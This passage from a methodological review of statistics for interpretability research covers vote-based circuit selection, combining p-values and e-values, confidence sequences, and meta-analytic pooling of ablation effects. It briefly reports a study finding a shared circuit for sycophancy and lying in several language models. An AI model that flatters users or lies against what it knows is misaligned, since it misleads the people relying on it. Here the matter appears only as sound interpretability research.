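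*Variable selection with error control* (Shah and Samworth, 2011) removed both assumptions by drawing the subsamples in non-overlapping pairs. Suppose a method selects 50 of 1,000 variables per run, so the average variable's chance of selection is 5%. With a cutoff of 0.6, their procedure keeps on average at most a quarter as many variables with a lower chance than that as a single run on half the data would. But this limit applies to variables that the method seldom selects, whether or not they are irrelevant. If the method reliably selects a variable for a bad reason, the vote will keep it. They argue that selection probability is the right quantity to study because a vote over reruns can only reflect which variables the underlying method tends to select.

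### Voting over pruning settings

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) adapts stability selection to attribution graphs. An attribution graph maps how learned features inside a model influence one another and the output on a single prompt. The full graph is too large to read, so researchers prune it to the nodes and edges that carry most of the influence. The resulting circuit depends on the thresholds they choose.

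CIRCUS prunes the same graph under several settings and scores each edge by the share of settings in which it survives. Edges that survive every setting form the core. Parekh labels the others contingent if they survive at least half the settings, meaning that they may belong to alternative pathways, and noise if they survive fewer.

If each setting only prunes harder than the one before, the edges common to all of them are the edges of the harshest setting, so the vote adds no information. Parekh avoids this by using some settings that pair a strict threshold for nodes with a loose one for edges, and others that do the reverse. With nine such settings, the core matched a single setting's circuit on 8 of 50 prompts for the model Gemma-2-2B and on none of 20 for Llama-3.2-1B.

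To check that the core has a causal effect, Parekh copied its node activations from a prompt with one answer into a prompt with another and measured how far the output moved towards the first answer. Over 20 prompts the average shift was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes and 34.2 for all the nodes that survived any setting. Nodes matched to the core on influence produced a shift of only 1.6. This is oddly smaller than the shift from random nodes, and suggests either that influence is a poor guide to causal effect or that 20 prompts are too few. The experiment tested the core as a group. In an approximate test of individual edges, the rank correlation between an edge's vote share and the effect of ablating it was only 0.29.

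Parekh also used an adaptive rule that sets the cutoff at the highest vote share at which the circuit retains nearly as much influence as the best single setting. The resulting cutoff was 100% on all 70 prompts. This is weak evidence for requiring unanimity, because the rule lowers the cutoff only when the strictest one loses too much influence. The strictest cutoff lost little here, probably because the edges that only some settings kept were weak. In a run with 25 settings, edges kept by all of them had about 70 times as much influence on average as edges kept by only one. Retained influence is also a property of the graph, and Parekh doesn't treat it as a causal measure. The error limit from stability selection doesn't apply either, since the settings are a fixed list chosen by the researcher.

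### Voting over subsamples of prompts

Anani and colleagues vote over random subsets of the data (prompts, for a language model). Their method comes from randomized smoothing, a technique for guaranteeing that small changes to a classifier's input won't change its answer. In each of 1,000 rounds, they delete each prompt with a fixed probability and run a circuit-finding algorithm on the rest. A component goes into the circuit if the algorithm includes it with probability above a threshold τ, and stays out if the algorithm excludes it with probability above τ. Otherwise the method abstains, leaving the component out of the circuit without classing it as irrelevant. Because 1,000 rounds only estimate these probabilities, either decision must also pass a significance test.

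In return for the strict threshold, researchers get a guarantee about how far they could change the data set without reversing a verdict. The guarantee covers up to r insertions, deletions or substitutions of prompts, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(deletion probability), rounded down

With τ = 0.95 and a deletion probability of 0.9, this gives log(0.55) / log(0.9) = 5.67, so r = 5. A changed prompt can affect a round only if the round keeps it. A round deletes all five changed prompts with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59, so the changes can affect at most 41% of rounds. A component that had over 95% of the votes would therefore keep over 54%. With six changes, it could fall to 48% and lose its majority.

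Anani and colleagues state a guarantee that the certified verdict stays the same, but their proof establishes only that the component keeps its majority. If its share fell from 96% to 60%, the method would abstain on a second run, and the component would drop out of the circuit.

The largest guarantees are also hard to interpret. On the greater-than task, they certify verdicts against 50 or more changes using a deletion probability of 0.99. The data set has 100 prompts, so a round keeps one prompt on average and more than a third of rounds would keep none, which makes it unclear what a vote among the rounds measures.

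The certified circuits are smaller and no less accurate. On IOI, the certified circuit gets every answer right with 12.9% of GPT-2 small's edges, while the circuit found by the same algorithm without voting needs 30%. On image classifiers, Anani and colleagues also compared their method with a plain majority vote over the same 1,000 subsamples. The certified circuits were more accurate on all five sets of test images, and the researchers attribute this to leaving out neurons with split votes.

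Their accuracy score can overstate how well a circuit recognizes images, however. They build one circuit for each class of image, such as crocodiles, and test it only on images of that class. A pruned network that answered "crocodile" to every picture would therefore score 100%. On a set of photographs selected to fool classifiers, the full network gets 7% right and the certified circuits get 94%. Some of that gain may come from a bias towards the class rather than better recognition of it.

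Both methods did well with thresholds near unanimity because reruns share a method and a model, so a component with a large measured effect gets nearly every vote. This doesn't justify requiring unanimity across different causal tests. A head that passed each of 1,000 independent tests with probability 0.8 would get about 800 votes and essentially never reach 950.

### Why repeated selection is not enough

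The vote can't correct for a choice that all the runs share, such as the ablation method. Miller and colleagues' toy transformer has an edge that carries only word positions. A vote over 1,000 reruns on different prompts would be unanimous for leaving this edge out if the runs used resample ablation, and unanimous for including it if they used zero ablation.

Stable selection can also favour components that matter to every task, which may explain why the most consistent circuits in Li and Subramani's experiments were barely task-specific. In Llama-3.2-3B, they found that the components shared between tasks' circuits were mostly MLP blocks, and that the few shared attention heads had general-purpose roles.

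A second method with different weaknesses is a better check than repeating the first. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) first tests heads one at a time, ranks them by necessity and sufficiency, and keeps only those whose ablation hurts the target task more than three control conditions. It then runs a separate search that suppresses a growing group of heads together, at each step adding the head that causes the largest further drop. The group search can reveal heads that single-head tests would miss, however often they were rerun, because other heads make up for their loss.

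Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, measured how much repeated selection can mislead. They used sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that break a model's activations down into many simpler features, to look for features that make a model start translating. They ran the same search in four settings: English to Chinese with an English instruction, Chinese to English with a Chinese instruction, and Chinese to Japanese once with each instruction language. To qualify in a setting, a feature had to be active on most prompts, and ablating it had to shift the model's internal state in nearly the same direction every time.

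In Gemma 2, between 42 and 83 features qualified in each setting, and 22 qualified in all four. In Gemma 3, 22 features also qualified in all four. Nguyen and colleagues then doubled each of these features, and separately set it to zero, while the model translated 862 new examples. A feature that starts translation should improve the results when doubled and harm them when removed. They found one feature in each model that did both clearly. In Gemma 2, doubling it raised a standard translation score by 2.3 to 5.2 points across the four settings, and removing it lowered the score by 0.5 to 5.9. The effect held in all 23 language combinations they tried, and doubling the feature did little for summarising or picking out names.

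So a unanimous vote over four settings produced 22 candidates per model, one of which had a strong and consistent effect. That number depends partly on how large an effect must be to count as strong. In Gemma 3, six other features changed the score in the expected direction in all eight tests, mostly by less than a point. The researchers tested features one at a time, so some of the rest might matter in combination.

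Their results also show that counting passes can hide differences between components when the tests measure different things. Removing feature 273 in layer 12 of Gemma 3 lowered the translation score by 10 to 20 points, more than removing any other candidate, but doubling it also made translation worse. Doubling feature 6005 in layer 11 improved translation slightly in every setting, and removing it made almost no difference. If any consistent effect in the expected direction counts as a pass, each feature passes one of the two tests. A 1-of-2 rule would therefore accept both, although the model can barely translate without the first and translates almost as well without the second. Such a rule supports only the claim that a feature has at least one of the two properties, which is the kind of claim that partial conjunction tests assess.

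## Combining p-values and e-values across tests

In a vote across tests, a head gets the same credit for barely passing a test as for passing it by a wide margin. If a researcher combines the p-values instead, a strong result in one test can make up for a weak one in another. Whether this is appropriate depends on the claim, because different ways of combining p-values test different null hypotheses.

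Suppose a researcher runs three tests on a head and computes a p-value for each, taking as the null hypothesis that the head has no average effect in that test. There are three ways to join these into a single null:

- **Global null:** the head has no effect in any test. Rejecting it supports the claim that the head has an effect in at least one.
- **Conjunction null:** the head has no effect in at least one test. Rejecting it supports the claim that the head has an effect in all of them. Berger's intersection-union test rejects this null.
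- **Partial conjunction null:** the head has an effect in fewer than k tests. Rejecting it supports the claim that the head has an effect in at least k.

Brain-imaging researchers proposed a test of the third null in 2005, and Benjamini and Heller developed a more general one in 2008. The other two nulls are its extreme cases (k = 1 and k = n). *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) uses the third null to test whether one algorithm beats another on at least k of n data sets, because rejecting the global null shows only that it wins on at least one.

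### The dispute in brain imaging

Brain-imaging researchers argued over these nulls in 2005, in two papers in the same issue of *NeuroImage*. They often look for regions active in both task A and task B. Karl Friston and colleagues had introduced a method for this in 1999, and the SPM software made it widely available. At each point in the brain, SPM took the weakest result across the tasks and calculated how often it would be at least that strong if no task had any effect.

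Nichols, Brett and colleagues (2005), in *Valid Conjunction Inference with the Minimum Statistic*, objected that this tests the global null, so a significant result implies only that one or more of the effects are real. They surveyed recent studies and found that researchers very often took such a result to mean that all the effects were real.

If none of three independent tests has a real effect, all three p-values fall below 0.368 about 5% of the time, because 0.368³ = 0.05. A rule that uses 0.368 as the threshold would therefore count a region with three p-values of 0.36 as significant. It would also pass a region with two very strong effects and none in the third task about 37% of the time. Like Berger, Nichols and colleagues proposed that each comparison must be significant on its own at the usual threshold.

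Friston, Penny and Glaser (2005), in *Conjunction revisited*, accepted that this procedure was valid but called it very conservative, particularly for researchers who test many locations at once. They also argued that researchers generally don't need to show that all n effects are real. When the comparisons all test for the same treatment, evidence of at least one effect is enough. When the comparisons involve different tasks and u of them share an effect of no interest, it is enough to show more than u effects. Friston and colleagues added a test of this kind to SPM. Its p-value for a claim of at least k effects in n independent tests is the largest of the n p-values, raised to the power n − k + 1.

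The two groups agreed on what each procedure could show but disagreed about which claim researchers needed to make. Interpretability researchers have the same choice. Repeated ablations that use different baselines to detect one causal role resemble Friston's comparisons of the same treatment. A claim that an attention head is necessary, sufficient and specific needs the procedure that Nichols and colleagues recommend.

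### One head with three p-values

Suppose a head has p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.30, so that it passes two of three tests at the usual 5% threshold.

Fisher's method adds the logarithms:

−2 × (ln 0.01 + ln 0.04 + ln 0.30) = 18.06

If the tests are independent and the head has no effect in any of them, this number follows a chi-squared distribution with 6 degrees of freedom, two for each test. The probability of 18.06 or more is then 0.006.

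Stouffer's method converts each p-value into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a normal distribution has that much probability left in its upper tail. It then adds the z-scores and divides by the square root of the number of tests:

(2.33 + 1.75 + 0.52) / √3 = 2.66

This corresponds to a p-value of 0.004. Both methods give a smaller p-value than any single test because results in the same direction are stronger evidence together than separately.

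The Cauchy method averages tan(π × (0.5 − p)) over the tests and converts the average back into a p-value:

(31.8 + 7.9 + 0.7) / 3 = 13.5

combined p-value = 0.5 − arctan(13.5) / π = 0.024

The harmonic mean gives nearly the same answer:

3 / (1/0.01 + 1/0.04 + 1/0.30) = 0.023

For the claim that at least two effects are real, Benjamini and Heller drop the k − 1 smallest p-values and combine the rest. Wang and Owen (2015), in *Admissibility in Partial Conjunction Testing*, show that this is the best available approach among symmetric rules where a smaller p-value never weakens the combined result. Here k = 2, so the researcher drops 0.01 and combines 0.04 and 0.30. The simplest way is the Bonferroni method, which multiplies the smallest remaining p-value by the number remaining:

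2 × 0.04 = 0.08

The method drops the smallest p-value because a head with only one real effect could have an extremely small p-value in the test for that effect, which would not be evidence of a second effect.

The table adds some further methods, and shows what a small result would support in each case.

| Method | Result | Claim it would support | Dependence it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stouffer | 0.004 | At least one effect | None |
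| Fisher | 0.006 | At least one effect | None |
| Harmonic mean | 0.023 | At least one effect | Mild, and only approximately |
| Cauchy | 0.024 | At least one effect | Mild, and only approximately |
| Simes | 0.03 | At least one effect | Some positive dependence |
| Bonferroni | 0.03 | At least one effect | Any |
| Harmonic mean × 2.75 | 0.064 | At least one effect | Any |
| Twice the average | 0.23 | At least one effect | Any |
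| Partial conjunction, Bonferroni form | 0.08 | At least two effects | Any |
| Maximum | 0.30 | All three effects | Any |

A researcher can also test k = 1, 2 and 3 in order and stop at the first failure. This gives a lower confidence bound on the number of real effects, as Heller (2012) notes in *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"*. With the Bonferroni form, the head's p-values for the three tests are 0.03, 0.08 and 0.30, so the researcher can be 95% confident of at least one effect and 90% confident of at least two.

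In a 2-of-3 vote, a head with no effects passes at least two of three independent tests at the 5% threshold with probability 0.007, so two passes are good evidence against the global null. But a head with one strong effect needs only one false positive in the other two tests, which has a probability of almost 10%, so two passes are much weaker evidence of two effects.

### When one test dominates

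A head with p-values of 0.0001, 0.9 and 0.9 gets 0.004 from Fisher's method, a stronger result than the 0.006 for the head above. If the first test has a technical fault, this combined result is worthless. Stouffer's method gives 0.25 here, but a single extreme p-value can dominate it too. Wang and Owen compare five p-values between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁶ with a set in which one is 10⁻²⁰⁰ and the others are between 0.4 and 0.7. Both methods give the second set a smaller combined p-value.

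This matters for the p-values in Huang (2026), *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* Huang looked for heads that help GPT-2 small repeat a sequence of four words. To avoid choosing and testing heads on the same data, Huang picked the five heads with the largest effects on half the prompts and measured their effects on the other half. Ablating one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on average. None of 1,000 random sets of five heads had an average effect that large, which gives a p-value of (0 + 1) / (1,000 + 1), or about 0.001.

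Huang also tested whether ablating these heads hurt copying more than arithmetic, compared with ablating random heads. The p-value was 0.078, and it rose to 0.274 in a larger run. Fisher's method would combine 0.078 with the earlier test's 0.001 to give 0.0008, or 0.0025 using the larger run's p-value. Neither result is valid, because both tests use the effect on copying and so aren't independent. For the claim that the heads have a large effect and that the effect is specific to copying, the right combined p-value is the larger of the two tests' p-values, which is 0.078 in the first run and 0.274 in the larger one. Huang concludes that the experiment does not support specificity in GPT-2 small.

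Huang also found a problem that no p-value would have revealed. Existing code for ablating a head zeroed part of the attention layer's output after the layer had already mixed its heads together. The five heads this code ranked as most important did not overlap with the top five from the corrected version.

Partial conjunction tests prevent one result from dominating, but they can also ignore real differences in strength. In another of Wang and Owen's examples, a researcher wants evidence of at least four effects in five tests. If the fifth p-value is 0.8, three p-values of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and one of 0.049 are treated as slightly weaker evidence than four of 0.048. Wang and Owen explain that the test measures how many effects are real, and three overwhelming results are little evidence of a fourth effect.

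### When the tests are not independent

If a researcher runs all three tests on the same prompts, an unusual sample can push all three p-values in the same direction. In the extreme case, the three p-values are always identical, so the second and third tests add no information. At the 5% level, Fisher's method would then reject a true global null 12% of the time, and Stouffer's would reject it 17% of the time.

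The Cauchy and Simes methods would still reject it 5% of the time. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) prove in *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* that, within two broad classes of methods, only these two need the same threshold for independent tests as for identical ones. This doesn't guarantee that they keep the false-positive rate at 5% under every kind of dependence between those extremes. A method with that guarantee must use a stricter threshold, so it detects fewer real effects.

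*Combining p-values via averaging* (Vovk and Wang, 2012) derives the corrections needed when p-values are combined by averaging. The ordinary average has to be doubled, and no smaller factor works in general. The harmonic mean of three p-values must be multiplied by about 2.75, which raises the example head's result from 0.023 to 0.064, above the usual threshold. Doubling the ordinary average gives 0.23, because one large p-value raises the average so much. Bonferroni does better here, at 0.03, because it uses only the smallest p-value.

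For partial conjunction tests, too, the method for combining the remaining p-values must be valid for whatever dependence exists among them, as *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis* (2021) states. Fisher's method would combine 0.04 and 0.30 into 0.065 instead of 0.08, but that result would be valid only if the tests were independent.

When the raw measurements are available, a researcher can account for the dependence without having to model it. Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2016), in *Non-parametric combination and related permutation tests for neuroimaging*, do this by shuffling the data in the same way for every test. For an attention head measured on the same prompts in three tests, the procedure could be:

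1. Combine the three results with any suitable formula, such as Fisher's.
2. For each prompt, toss a coin. On tails, reverse the sign of the head's effect on that prompt in all three tests at once.
3. Recompute the combined result, and repeat the coin tosses many times.
4. Take as the p-value the share of runs, including the original, with a combined result at least as strong as the original.

Because the three effects on a prompt always change sign together, the shuffled data keep the dependence between the tests. The procedure assumes that, under the global null, the effects are distributed symmetrically around zero.

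These methods handle chance errors that the tests share, but they can't correct a shared bias. If a poor ablation baseline damages the model in all three tests, the head really does have an effect in each of them, and more data will only make the p-values smaller.

### E-values

An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Vovk and Wang (2019) explain it in *E-values* as the result of a bet. A researcher stakes one unit of money against the null, at odds that bring no profit on average if the null is true. The e-value is the amount the researcher has afterwards. If the null is true, the chance of ending up with 20 or more is at most 1 in 20, so the reciprocal of an e-value can serve as a p-value.

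A likelihood ratio is an e-value. In the standard example, a pass multiplies the stake by 8 and a fail multiplies it by 0.22. For a head without the causal role, the average is

0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 0.222 = 1

If the tests are independent, the researcher can multiply their e-values. A head with two passes and one fail gets 8 × 8 × 0.222 = 14.2. Multiplication also works for sequential tests, where each e-value has an expected value of at most 1 given the earlier results. The researcher can therefore use the first result to design the second test, then run it on fresh prompts.

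If the dependence between the tests is unknown, the researcher can average the e-values, because the expected value of an average doesn't depend on how its parts are related. The same head then gets (8 + 8 + 0.222) / 3 = 5.4. Vovk and Wang prove that whenever another rule that treats the tests alike and is valid under any dependence gives an e-value above 1, the average is at least as high. *Merging sequential e-values via martingales* (2020) contrasts e-values with p-values, which are easy to combine when they are independent but hard to combine when they may depend on each other in any way.

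Not knowing how the tests depend on each other can greatly reduce the combined e-value. A head that passes all three tests gets 512 by multiplication but 8 by averaging. If the three tests always agree, 8 is correct, because three passes are then no more informative than one.

A researcher who has only p-values can convert them. One formula that Vovk and Wang give is

e = 1 / (2 × √p)

which turns 0.01, 0.04 and 0.30 into 5, 2.5 and 0.91. Their product is 11.4 and their average is 2.8. On a scale by the statistician Harold Jeffreys, which Vovk and Wang recommend as a rule of thumb, the first is strong evidence against the null and the second is barely worth mentioning. Both are evidence only against the global null.

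Converting p-values to e-values also loses information. The reciprocal of the combined e-value, 11.4, gives a p-value of 0.088, whereas Fisher's method gives 0.006 under the same assumption of independence. It is therefore better to construct the e-value directly, as a likelihood ratio or as a series of bets on the individual measurements.

### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Asiaee uses bets of this kind in Certified Interventional Fidelity, a method for putting confidence bounds on the average score of a circuit or component. The researcher first declares a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions, and a score between 0 and 1. The quantity to be estimated, called the estimand, is the average score over both distributions.

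For IOI, Asiaee denoises a set of heads and scores it by the share of the lost logit difference that denoising recovers. Scores below 0 count as 0 and scores above 1 count as 1, so a set that overshoots the clean logit difference counts as a full recovery.

Researchers often look at their results as they come in and stop when the evidence seems strong enough. This invalidates an ordinary 95% confidence interval, because each look is another chance for the interval to miss the true average. Asiaee instead uses confidence sequences, which are series of intervals that have a 95% probability of all containing the true average, however often the researcher looks.

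The simpler version, based on Hoeffding's inequality, depends only on the number of samples. The other version uses bets. For each candidate average m, the researcher starts with one unit of money and bets that the true average is different. After each score the money is multiplied by

1 + λ × (score − m)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen from earlier results and limited to between −0.5 and 0.5. If m is the true average, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The researcher therefore rules out every m for which it does.

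A rough calculation shows why this can be fast. Asiaee's 13-head IOI circuit had an average recovery of 0.972. If every score were 0.972, the largest allowed bet against m = 0.90 would multiply the money by 1.036 each time, and the money would reach 20 after about 85 samples. Asiaee's procedure, which starts with a bet of zero, needed 102 samples to certify a recovery of at least 0.90, while the Hoeffding version needed 1,875. To certify at least 0.95, the betting version needed 357 samples, and the Hoeffding version had not done so after 2,000.

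Part of this 18-fold reduction comes from comparing against Asiaee's Hoeffding sequence, which needs many more samples because it allows stopping at any time. A researcher who fixed the sample size in advance could expect to certify 0.90 with about 360 samples using the ordinary Hoeffding interval.

Asiaee also tested how often the bounds were right on a small image classifier, checking the results every 10 samples and stopping as soon as a chosen value could be excluded. Over 500 runs, the nominal 95% betting sequence contained the true average 96.6% of the time. The Hoeffding sequence contained it in every run, which confirms that this sequence is wider than necessary.

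The certificate for the 13-head circuit applies to the heads as a set and doesn't show that each one contributes. Asiaee certified a recovery of at least 0.90 for the three name mover heads alone after 110 samples. The estimated recovery for these three heads was 0.964, almost as high as for all 13.

More fundamentally, the method solves an estimation problem. Asiaee says it cannot settle whether the chosen score captures the causal structure the researcher cares about. Even with a precise bound on recovery from denoising, the researcher would not know whether the heads are necessary or whether another corrupted prompt would give a different answer.

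### Correcting for 144 heads

Even with one combined p-value per head, testing many heads can produce false positives. If none of the 144 heads had any effect, about seven would still have p-values below 0.05.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of heads, giving 0.05 / 144 = 0.00035. The chance of one or more false acceptances is then at most 5%, regardless of how the heads depend on each other. The example head fails this threshold under every method above.

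The Bonferroni correction is less of a burden than it looks when prompts are easy to produce, because a researcher can use more of them to offset the lost power. Keeping an 80% chance of detecting a given effect would take about three times as many prompts to test all the heads as to test one, and about five times as many for a graph of 32,491 edges. Winkler and colleagues describe an alternative that shuffles the data repeatedly, records the strongest result across all tests in each shuffle, and sets the threshold from the distribution of those maxima. This threshold is usually more lenient than Bonferroni's if the heads' results are correlated.

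Researchers who can tolerate a few mistakes often control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false acceptances among all acceptances. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

p(i) ≤ i × α / 144

where i is its position in the list. It accepts that head and every head before it. The threshold thus depends on how many other heads have small p-values. With α = 0.05, a head with a combined p-value of 0.006 would pass if at least 18 of the 144 had p-values that small. The procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below α when the heads' p-values are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence.

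In the standard example, the choice of error rate determines how many passes to require. A head without the causal role passes all three tests with probability 0.001 and at least two with probability 0.028. Even three passes would not be enough under Bonferroni. With typical results, Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% would accept only the heads with three passes, about 12. At 20% it would also accept the heads with two passes, about 25 in total, of which on average about 14% would lack the causal role.

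*Detecting Multiple Replicating Signals using Adaptive Filtering Procedures* (2016) poses the same kind of problem for genes, testing whether each one has an effect in at least k of n studies. Interpretability researchers have mostly corrected individual results for multiple testing instead of combining them. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to 95 p-values from a study of models trained on gene activity, and 63 remain significant.

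*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) argues that models use a shared circuit for sycophancy and lying, and applies the same correction to three causal tests on six models. In the three Gemma models, all three tests were significant. The other models had mixed results:

| Model | Mean ablation | Projection ablation | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.023 |
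| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.87 | 0.00035 | 0.017 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.42 | below 10⁻¹² | below 10⁻¹⁵ |

The paper attributes the high p-values to the test conditions. The behaviour was already at its maximum rate in Qwen3-8B and was rare in Llama-3.3-70B, and the ablated heads in Llama-3.1-70B were less than 1% of the total. If that explanation is right, these failures are weak evidence about whether the circuit exists. A high p-value can mean that the effect is absent or that the test had little chance of detecting it.

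A low p-value can be just as uninformative about a head's importance. If an edge's effect had a standard deviation of half its mean, like many of those that Méloux and colleagues measured, the average over ten prompts would be more than six standard errors from zero, however small the effect was. With enough prompts, almost every component with any effect will be statistically significant. To exclude trivial effects, a researcher has to test against a minimum effect size, as Asiaee does, or work with the effect sizes directly.

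## Averaging effect sizes and attribution scores

Two heads can have the same p-value even if one has ten times the effect of the other. Suppose removing one head lowers the logit difference by 1%, removing another lowers it by 10%, and both effects have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across prompts. Both heads get a z-score of 2 if the researcher tests the first on 1,600 prompts and the second on 16.

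Votes also lose information about effect size. If a head must account for 5% of the logit difference to pass a test, a head with effects of 4.9% in three tests fails all of them. Another with effects of 5.1%, 5.1% and zero wins a 2-of-3 vote, although its average effect is only 3.4%. In *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook for reviewers of medical trials, Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) warn that such cut-points may be arbitrary and that turning measurements into yes-or-no results loses information.

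The alternative is to average the effects themselves, as medical researchers do when they pool several trials of a treatment in a meta-analysis.

### Three estimates for one head

Suppose a researcher ablates one head with three baselines, using new prompts each time, and records the share of the logit difference that the model loses. Each estimate has a standard error, which is the typical size of its sampling error.

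| Baseline | Effect | Standard error | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.02 | 5.0 |
| Zero | 0.06 | 0.04 | 1.5 |
| Resample | 0.20 | 0.04 | 5.0 |

The zero-ablation result is not significant at the 5% level, so the unanimous rule would reject the head.

The usual way to pool such estimates is inverse-variance weighting, in which each weight is 1 divided by the squared standard error. This gives the most precise average. Here the weights are 2,500, 625 and 625:

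pooled effect = (2,500 × 0.10 + 625 × 0.06 + 625 × 0.20) / 3,750 = 0.11

standard error = 1 / √3,750 = 0.016

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.078 to 0.142. The formula for the standard error assumes independent sampling errors. If all three tests use the same prompts, the researcher can average the three effects on each prompt and compute the standard error from those averages.

This is a fixed-effect analysis. Its interval normally rests on the assumption that the true effect is the same in all three tests, so that the estimates differ only by chance. Cochran's Q measures how well they fit that assumption:

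Q = sum of weight × (effect − pooled effect)² = 0.25 + 1.56 + 5.06 = 6.9

If the true effects were equal, Q would average 2, the number of tests minus one, and would reach 6.9 only about 3% of the time. A related statistic, I-squared, estimates how much of the variation between the results comes from real differences rather than sampling error:

I² = (Q − 2) / Q = 71%

*Measuring inconsistency in meta-analyses* (Higgins, Thompson and colleagues, 2003) presented I-squared as a way to judge whether trials agree. *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis* (Higgins and López-López, 2025) notes that people often mistake it for an absolute measure of how much the effects differ. It also depends on how precise the estimates are. If the researcher used four times as many prompts and got the same three estimates, Q would be 27.5 and I-squared would be 93%. With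 a quarter of the original number, Q would be 1.7 and I-squared would be 0%, its minimum. Because it is easy to run many prompts, I-squared will often be close to 100% in interpretability even when the differences are too small to matter.

A random-effects analysis assumes that the true effects themselves vary around an overall mean, usually following a normal distribution. Its standard deviation, τ, is in the same unit as the effects. The simplest common formula divides Q − 2 by a number calculated from the weights:

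τ² = 4.875 / 1,875 = 0.0026, so τ = 0.05

The researcher then adds τ² to each squared standard error and recalculates the weights. The pooled effect becomes 0.118, with an interval from 0.049 to 0.187. Mean ablation's weight falls from 67% to 41%, because its greater precision matters less when the tests really differ.

Three tests are too few to estimate τ well. *The heterogeneity statistic I2 can be biased in small meta-analyses* states that even Q is not very informative with so few estimates. Deeks and colleagues describe a correction for the uncertainty in τ. It would widen the interval here to −0.05 to 0.29, but they add that it can make intervals too wide when there are few studies.

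They also say that the choice between the two analyses should depend on what the researcher wants to claim, never on a test for heterogeneity. A random-effects interval applies to a wider population of tests, but researchers seldom draw their baselines at random from any population. For a claim about only these three baselines, an equally weighted average (0.12 here) is often better, because inverse-variance weights would pull the result towards whichever baseline the researcher had run on the most prompts.

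### When the average has a meaning

Miller and colleagues' toy transformer has an edge that looks essential under zero ablation and useless under resample ablation. Averaging the two effects would make the edge look moderately important, which is wrong under either definition of the task. Deeks and colleagues similarly warn that when trial results vary a lot, especially in direction, an average can be misleading and may describe an effect that exists in no population.

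An average over different things can still measure something broader. Reviewers may pool trials of several drugs in a class to learn how well the class works on average. Likewise, an average over three baselines can show how much removing a head hurts performance under typical removal methods, provided the researcher names those methods. It is less clear what the average of a noising and a denoising effect would measure. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) found that a circuit search gained nothing from maximising the sum of the two instead of the noising effect alone.

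The estimates also need a common unit. A fall of 0.3 in the logit difference and a fall of 0.3 in the probability of "Mary" are very different effects. Deeks and colleagues point out that mixing units can make consistent results look wildly inconsistent. There are several ways to convert them, each with a drawback:

- **Normalised recovery**, Zhang and Nanda's scale for denoising, magnifies the noise when the gap between the clean and corrupted runs is small.
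- **Standardising** divides each test's effects by their standard deviation across heads. One head with a huge effect then makes all the others look small.
- **Ranks** are comparable between any two methods. But the first and second heads are one rank apart whether their effects differ by 1% or tenfold, and some head always comes first, even if none matters.

The scores also have to use the same sign convention. Some methods give a negative score to a head that works against the right answer, while others measure only the size of its effect on the output. If one method scores such a head −0.3 and another scores it 0.3, the average is zero, the same as for a head that does nothing.

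### Two benchmark metrics, CPR and CMD

The most direct evidence on averaging comes from a benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*. One part of it compares methods that give every edge in a model an attribution score, a number estimating how much the edge affects the output. The evaluators use the scores to build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. For each circuit they replace everything outside it with values from a corrupted prompt and compute its faithfulness:

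f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m is the logit difference and "empty" means that every component is ablated. A circuit that behaves like the full model on this measure scores 1, and one that recovers nothing scores 0. Mueller and colleagues summarise the results in two numbers, where k is the share of edges in the circuit:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk, from k = 0 to 1

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, from k = 0 to 1

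CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the average faithfulness over all circuit sizes, and higher is better. It can exceed 1, because a circuit that omits components that make the right answer less likely can outperform the full model. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the average distance between the circuit's behaviour and the model's in either direction, so 0 is best. Random attribution scores give a CMD of about 0.7.

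Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) explain in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* that the benchmark ranks edges differently for CPR and CMD. For CPR it picks the edges with the highest scores, and for CMD those with the largest scores regardless of sign, so the two metrics are computed on different circuits. A single method can therefore have a CPR of 1.59 and a CMD of 0.03, even though a CMD of 0.03 means that faithfulness averages between 0.97 and 1.03 for the circuits it was computed on.

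Researchers have objected to both metrics. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation (2025)* objects that CMD penalises a method for correctly finding components with negative effects, since including them lowers the circuit's faithfulness. Vaidyanathan and colleagues object that both metrics weight all circuit sizes equally, so circuits with up to 5% of the edges, the ones small enough to study, determine only a twentieth of the score. In one of their comparisons, a method that recovered the behaviour with very small circuits had a CPR of 0.94, while a method that recovered nothing until the circuit held about 1% of the components, and then overshot the model, had a CPR of 1.01. A summary that gives small circuits more weight reversed the order, scoring the first method 0.76 and the second 0.59.

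### Averaging scores from several methods

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, tested whether merging scores from several methods gives better circuits. They started with three versions of attribution patching for edges. One is the basic gradient estimate, and the other two use integrated gradients, averaging over changes to either the input or internal activations. All three approximate the effect of patching one edge at a time, so Mondorf and colleagues assumed their scores were comparable.

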